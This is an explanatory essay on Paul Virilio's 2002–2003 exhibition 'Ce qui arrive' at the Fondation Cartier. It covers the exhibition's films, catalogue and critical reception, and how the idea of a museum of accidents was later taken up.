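Loops of archive television footage ran between the artists' films. Their subjects included the grounding of the tanker Amoco Cadiz off Brittany in 1978, the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, the loss of Challenger, and the explosion at the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse in 2001. Visitors could hear sirens, excited commentary and weeping witnesses across the floor, and Sterken found Mik's silent video the only restful place there.

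The foundation hoped the films and archive footage together would reveal "the mystery" of accidents that change people's lives. But investigators had explained most of these events years before. At Tenerife, for example, the captain of a KLM plane began his take-off in fog, without clearance, while a Pan Am plane was still on the runway. No camera filmed the collision, so television could show only the aftermath.

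### Ujica's film about Chernobyl

The centrepiece of the lower floor was *Unknown Quantity*, a 30-minute film by the Romanian-born director Andrei Ujica, shown on a loop. It is a staged conversation between Virilio and Svetlana Alexievich, a Belarusian writer who had interviewed hundreds of witnesses and victims of the Chernobyl disaster for her book *Voices from Chernobyl*. Ujica put almost no action on screen. He wanted to follow the tradition of the philosophical dialogue and to recall the early days of cinema.

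The film opens in an indistinct space, something between a corridor and a waiting room. The two speakers then appear below a window, surrounded by darkness. To Sterken they seemed to be in a deep cellar, while the Rotterdam film festival describes the setting as a public library. The one reference to film history that Ujica intended is to Andrei Tarkovsky's *Stalker* (1979), in which a guide leads people through a forbidden area called the Zone. Alexievich is such a guide, visiting Virilio from the contaminated land around Chernobyl. ZKM suggests that Virilio is another guide, who escaped to the city long ago.

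Both speakers regard Chernobyl as an accident of knowledge as well as a material one, because people still cannot grasp how deadly it was. The danger is hard to grasp because radiation has no colour or smell, and contaminated fields look like any others. It also lasts much longer than an explosion. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, loses half its radioactivity in about 30 years, so roughly a tenth is left after a century. Alexievich subtitled her book *Chronicle of the Future* and wrote in it that her witnesses had already seen what was still unknown to everyone else. A bare conversation suits this subject better than disaster footage would.

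PopMatters' *Unknown Quantity by Paul Virilio*, a review of the catalogue, quotes the passage that explains the English title. In it, Chernobyl is "an atypical event" and part of what one might call an "unknown quantity". Scientific progress is qualitative, but a "quantitative logic" goes with it, and the more intense the progress, the more catastrophic the accidents. PopMatters does not identify the speaker, but it is probably Virilio, who also contrasts quality with quantity in the foreword, where he sets the quality of the aeroplane beside the "quantity" of lives lost on September 11.

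The idea seems to be that people describe the benefits of an invention in detail and leave out damage they cannot quantify in advance. The phrase fits Chernobyl well, since estimates of how many people its radiation will eventually kill range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. It is much less clear that accidents grow with progress. The Tenerife collision killed 583 people in 1977, and no air accident in the following 25 years killed more, unless one counts September 11, as Virilio did.

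The noise of the other exhibits made the conversation hard to follow, and Sterken understood it only when he read the text in the catalogue. Later presentations made the film more prominent. On 16 October 2003 ZKM, which had co-produced it, showed it on the museum's balcony in an installation by Johannes Fischer, who combined the projection and a deliberately neutral auditorium in a single set. ZKM connected this with Virilio's idea of cinema as a "vision machine" and with Georges Méliès, the stage magician and early filmmaker, for whom cinema came out of a box of tricks. Ujica also made a version without the installation, intended for a monitor rather than a cinema screen, which the Rotterdam festival presented on DVD.

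### The catalogue

The catalogue came out in French and English versions in November 2002. The Fondation Cartier lists it as a hardback of 232 pages, 22 by 28 centimetres, with 310 colour reproductions and seven previously unpublished texts by Virilio. It also includes a text by Woods on *La Chute*, Alexievich's "Inspiration du mal" ("the inspiration of evil"), and the conversation from Ujica's film. Virilio's contributions later reappeared in *La Pensée exposée*, a collection of his texts and interviews for the foundation (reviewed by Trémeau, 2013).

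Most of the pictures in the catalogue come from the press, but it also includes works of art from three centuries. The pictures show blizzards, volcanic eruptions, earthquakes, leaking oil tanks, derailed trains and the debris of aircraft and space shuttles, among other subjects. Most of the photographs show no people, which the PopMatters reviewer found more disturbing than pictures of the injured would have been. The reviewer singled out a photograph of the Oklahoma City building bombed in 1995, with the occupants' everyday belongings spilling from its torn-open front.

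## How was the exhibition received, and were its critics right?

The most favorable review of the project was of its catalogue. Reviews from the French daily press are hard to find online, and the Fondation Cartier's page on the exhibition has no attendance figure, so most of the evidence of its reception comes from a few critics writing in English, Dutch and Catalan.

The reviewer for PopMatters thought that television news shows one accident after another without giving viewers time to think about them. One English bulletin followed a report on weapons inspectors looking for "smoking guns" in Iraq with one on rising gun ownership in England, without connecting the two. The reviewer called the catalogue "more than necessary" and believed that it lets people look at news pictures afresh by placing them in the context of art. The two news items have little in common except the word "gun",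 and a picture in an art book may need explaining as much as one on television. But a reader can stop at a photograph and go back to the text, which a visitor watching a film loop cannot do.

Bonet (2003), in *Llegint Paul Virilio en les imatges d'Aernouk Mik*, gives a sympathetic account of the exhibition. She describes a visitor besieged by blinding flames and half lost among corpses and ruined landscapes. A sixteenth-century engraving of the destruction of the Tower of Babel introduced the audiovisual material. Bonet thought the "documentary chaos" was intentional, and that the pictures came at visitors with an acceleration that matched the disasters. This is a reasonable defence of the noise Sterken complained about, but hard to reconcile with Virilio's promise of critical distance.

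### Was September 11 an accident?

Joseph Nechvatal, who lived in downtown New York and had experienced the ruins of the World Trade Center daily, called it irresponsible to put the attack in a museum of accidents, because "it was no accident". Datacide made the same complaint about the September 11 works, and found the word comparably misused only for Bruce Conner's film of an atomic test. People usually call something an accident when nobody meant it to happen, so using the word for a mass murder can seem to excuse the murderers.

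Virilio did not deny that the hijackers had acted deliberately. In the foreword he blames them for the "fatal confusion" of attack with accident, and condemns them for exceeding every limit set by religious or philosophical ethics. So he and Nechvatal disagreed mainly about whether the attack belonged in the museum.

People did confuse accidents and attacks. When the first plane hit the north tower at 8:46 on September 11, many assumed that a pilot had lost control, until the second plane struck at 9:03. When the AZF chemical plant in Toulouse exploded ten days later, some people suspected terrorism. A French minister said publicly that he could not rule it out, although the local prosecutor already thought an accident far more likely.

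The exhibition had good material for showing this. Wolfgang Staehle's webcam sent a picture every five seconds, so about 200 pictures fall between the two impacts. They record an attack that many viewers still thought was an accident. A caption marking those minutes would have made Virilio's point better than the foreword does, but none of the reviewers mentions one. Visitors to the lower floor first saw Tony Oursler's film of the ruins, and ruins look much the same whatever brought the building down. Nechvatal was right about the display, though somewhat unfair to Virilio's argument.

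One part of the disaster, the collapse of the towers, was an accident in Virilio's sense. Both towers survived the impacts, and few people expected them to fall. American investigators later concluded that the planes had knocked fireproofing off the steel, which the fires then weakened. The collapse therefore revealed a weakness that the towers already had, and engineers could learn from it. Sterken suspected that Lebbeus Woods wanted *La Chute* to get beyond the banality of the collapse, which had been traumatic for architects, but he did not find the installation convincing. Woods imagined the fall of a different building and left its cause open.

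### Did the exhibition repeat what it condemned?

Virilio wanted to protect the public from overexposure, yet the lower floor showed archive footage of well-known disasters on a loop. Sterken was surprised that someone so inclined to moralise had given in to the voyeuristic demand for more and more images of the same thing, and he compared the result to a funfair. Ordinary television viewers had already seen much of the footage, and he thought it confirmed that collective memory increasingly consists of images instead of facts. He regretted that the exhibition did not take this observation further.

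Datacide's reviewer asked how anyone could tell numbing exposure from discerning exposure when the pictures were the same. Being personal and first-hand may not have set the artists' films apart from the news, since, as the reviewer pointed out, the official coverage of September 11 also relied constantly on personal testimony. Sterken agreed about the pictures, and found nothing that distinguished Oursler's and Jonas Mekas's footage from what other people had filmed that morning.

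The reviewer also argued that visitors find it harder to keep a critical distance in a museum's contemplative silence than in a living room or a pub. This argument doesn't fit the Paris show, which was noisy. The complaint about familiar pictures is much stronger.

Nechvatal blamed Romanticism, because he thought the smoking ruins invited visitors to enjoy the sublime, the mixture of awe and terror that Romantic painters sought in storms and mountains. Edmund Burke, whom Nechvatal names as an inspiration for the movement, wrote in 1757 that danger is simply terrible when it presses too close, but can be delightful at a certain distance. This is a problem for Virilio, whose remedy was also distance, because a visitor who stands back from a picture of ruins may be admiring it instead of thinking about it.

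Nechvatal also complained that the show examined nothing individual about September 11 and, like television, showed no bodies. He exaggerated, because Mekas had included a photograph of a little girl. More bodies would have made the exhibition more like the "museum of horrors" that Virilio wanted to counter.

Two reviewers made an exception for the same work, Aernout Mik's video *Middlemen*. Sterken thought it was the only installation that rose above documentary. Bonet found its slowness and silence disturbing. She describes a 21-minute loop in which stunned brokers look up at a screen as if waiting for a miracle. A mannequin in the crowd copies one of the men, and a table of telephones starts to writhe. Viewers cannot tell at first whether they are watching the news or a fiction, and they never learn what happened before or after.

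*Middlemen* also ran on a loop, so looping alone cannot have been the problem with the archive footage. Mik had made something that television had not already shown, and viewers had to work out what they were seeing. He achieved the critical distance that the foreword promises, though his video does not explain why a market crashes.

### Disasters without causes

The foreword calls for a museum of all accidents, "from natural catastrophes to industrial and scientific disasters". Datacide's reviewer objected that events as different as September 11, Chernobyl and the San Francisco earthquake share only their unexpectedness and impressive destruction. Those features suit photographs and eyewitness reports. But the events differ in their "particular, slow histories", and a museum that leaves those histories out detaches each event from its causes.

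A visitor watching film of the burning building at Chernobyl would not learn what caused the accident or what designers should learn from it. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They ran the reactor at low power, where it was unstable, and withdrew most of the control rods. When they shut it down, the returning rods briefly raised the power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Soviet officials at first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 an international advisory group gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The lesson for designers is that they must correct known flaws and warn the people who run the machine.

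At the AZF plant in Toulouse, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse and killed 31 people. French judges eventually attributed the explosion to contamination with a chlorine compound, which the company disputed, but the cause was far from settled in 2002. Even so, an exhibition could have used a map to show that the city had grown until homes and schools stood close to the plant, which put many people in danger whatever set off the explosion. In July 2003, four months after *Ce qui arrive* closed, France passed a law that provided for limits on building around hazardous plants.

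The objection is therefore right about the archive footage, which showed the destruction at both places but did not explain it. Andrei Ujica's film covered Chernobyl in more depth, but it was about how people live with the consequences.

The Datacide reviewer goes too far in claiming that no calculation of probability can make an accident intelligible. Feynman's figures for the space shuttle did much to explain why NASA should have expected to lose one. Putting natural and industrial disasters together is also sometimes useful. Richer points out that an earthquake and a tsunami preceded the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, but that negligence in the plant's design and maintenance caused it. He says uncontrolled building on low coasts is the usual reason that flooding from the sea now does more damage. A museum that traced such chains of causes would have good reason to ignore the distinction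 between natural and industrial disasters.

But Virilio's category of the accident was so broad that his readers could apply it to almost anything, even a planned war. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, which began ten days before the exhibition closed, PopMatters described the coming war as a "new, pre-planned accident". Datacide's reviewer, writing after the invasion had begun, was reminded of pre-emptive war by Virilio's praise of "preventive intelligence".

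### Art or sociology

Steve Redhead admired Virilio but thought people needed a sociology of the accident, a study of how organisations and networks fail, as well as the art of the accident that Virilio had produced. Redhead noticed that television broadcasters lose interest in a disaster once officials say it was an accident and not terrorism, which is when he thought people should start asking about the system. He argued that September 11 was itself partly a failure of intelligence agencies, airport security and air defence, which is a better reason for including it in the museum than the one Virilio gave.

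Much of this sociology already existed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where failures spread before anyone can step in. This resembles Virilio's "unusual and yet inevitable", but Perrow limits his claim to certain systems, so it applies to a nuclear plant and much less to most factories. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA accepted damaged seals for several years before the explosion that the exhibition showed.

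Virilio presented the show as a pilot for a museum that would encourage "preventive understanding", and Redhead's objection applies to that larger claim. It may be unfair, though, to expect sociology from the Fondation Cartier, an art foundation that had promised only to open a discussion.

In *Steve Redhead's First Post*, a message to an art mailing list during the financial crisis, Redhead (2008) nevertheless credits Virilio with predicting the effects of "speeded up, interlinked stock exchange trading programmes". This praise seems misplaced, because bad mortgage loans and heavily indebted banks caused the crisis, and fast trading played little part in it.

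In the same message Redhead repeats the art critic Keith Patrick's view that the museum of accidents is a modern equivalent of the war memorial and its "lest we forget". Patrick thought that as international terrorism replaced war between states, people would find it harder to tell acts of war from accidents and natural disasters. His comparison suits the catalogue, which PopMatters called "a work of mourning". A memorial does not have to explain why people died, so on this view the missing causes matter less. But memorials often name the dead, and most of the catalogue's photographs show no people.

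After Redhead's message, Timothy Murray, a curator of new media art at Cornell University, complained on the same list that Virilio's tastes kept him away from the most interesting new work. In *The art of the accident*, Murray (2008) gives the example of Beatriz da Costa, who fitted pigeons with small devices that mapped air pollution as they flew. Virilio had told Murray in an interview that "the accident is the future form of art", but he disliked dance that replaced performers' bodies with electronic images. Murray traced this dislike to the traditions of French classical theatre.

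The complaint is only half right about *Ce qui arrive*, since Staehle had used a webcam and Stephen Vitiello had built a sound installation that visitors could disturb with a camera flash. But da Costa's pigeons made a slow, invisible kind of harm measurable, and nothing reviewers described in Paris did that. Nechvatal made a related complaint, that such a controlled exhibition had only "the LOOK of the accident". The films did run the same way every time, but Vitiello's installation was the clearest exception to this complaint.

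### What happened to the museum

Virilio returned to the project in *The Accident of Art* (2005), a book of conversations with Sylvère Lotringer whose last chapter is called "The Museum of Accidents". According to Burns's review, the two men proposed exhibiting social, legal and historical documents, physical reconstructions, and montages of news coverage, whereas the 1986 essay had proposed almost nothing but moving images. Legal and historical documents could have supplied the causes that critics had found missing from the Paris exhibition. Burns found the book insightful, but thought its ideas rarely stayed coherent for long.

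*The Accident of Art* also makes it less clear that Virilio wanted only to prevent accidents. According to the description by its publisher, Semiotext(e), he claims that accidents "can free us from speed's inertia". He had told Murray that he was an "amateur of accident", and in French an *amateur* is an enthusiast.

In 2012 the Fondation Cartier collected the texts Virilio had written for it as *La Pensée exposée*. Reviewing the book, Trémeau accepted that Virilio's fears were reasonable and political warnings necessary, and he thought Fukushima had confirmed both points. But he found the book exhausting, particularly its invented words in capital letters, and he learned little from it about the art. In the preface, the foundation's director, Hervé Chandès, called the exhibition a "revelationary" art. Trémeau objected that revelation, unlike thought, requires a believer. He recommended reading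 J. G. Ballard or Philip K. Dick instead.

On 30 October 2023 the Fondation Cartier held an evening about Virilio to mark the publication of his collected works. The programme, *The end of the world is a concept without a future*, lists among the speakers a particle physicist, a neurosurgeon and Eyal Weizman, the director of Forensic Architecture. This research group at Goldsmiths in London has used videos and digital models to work out how particular disasters happened, including the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut. It often starts from the kind of footage that *Ce qui arrive* showed and uses it as evidence about causes.

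The foundation moved to the Palais-Royal in October 2025. Fondation Cartier's *Exit* describes a symposium that the foundation organised in its first year there. The symposium was about a different project that Virilio had inspired, an installation that maps human migration.

The permanent museum still does not exist, though others have taken up parts of the idea. *The Museum of Failures*, which the artists' group Disnovation.org began in 2016, opens with a passage from Virilio's foreword. The group used workshops and an online database to collect abandoned projects, business flops and malfunctions as well as disasters. It exhibited in Basel and Geneva in 2017.

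Japan Airlines has come closer to creating a working museum of accidents, without any evident connection to Virilio. In 2006 it opened a centre near Haneda airport in Tokyo, mainly to train its own staff. The centre displays wreckage from the Boeing 747 crash that killed 520 people in August 1985, including the rear pressure bulkhead, which failed because technicians had repaired it wrongly seven years earlier. Virilio had banned wreckage from his museum, but the airline's employees can see from it where the fatal mistake was.
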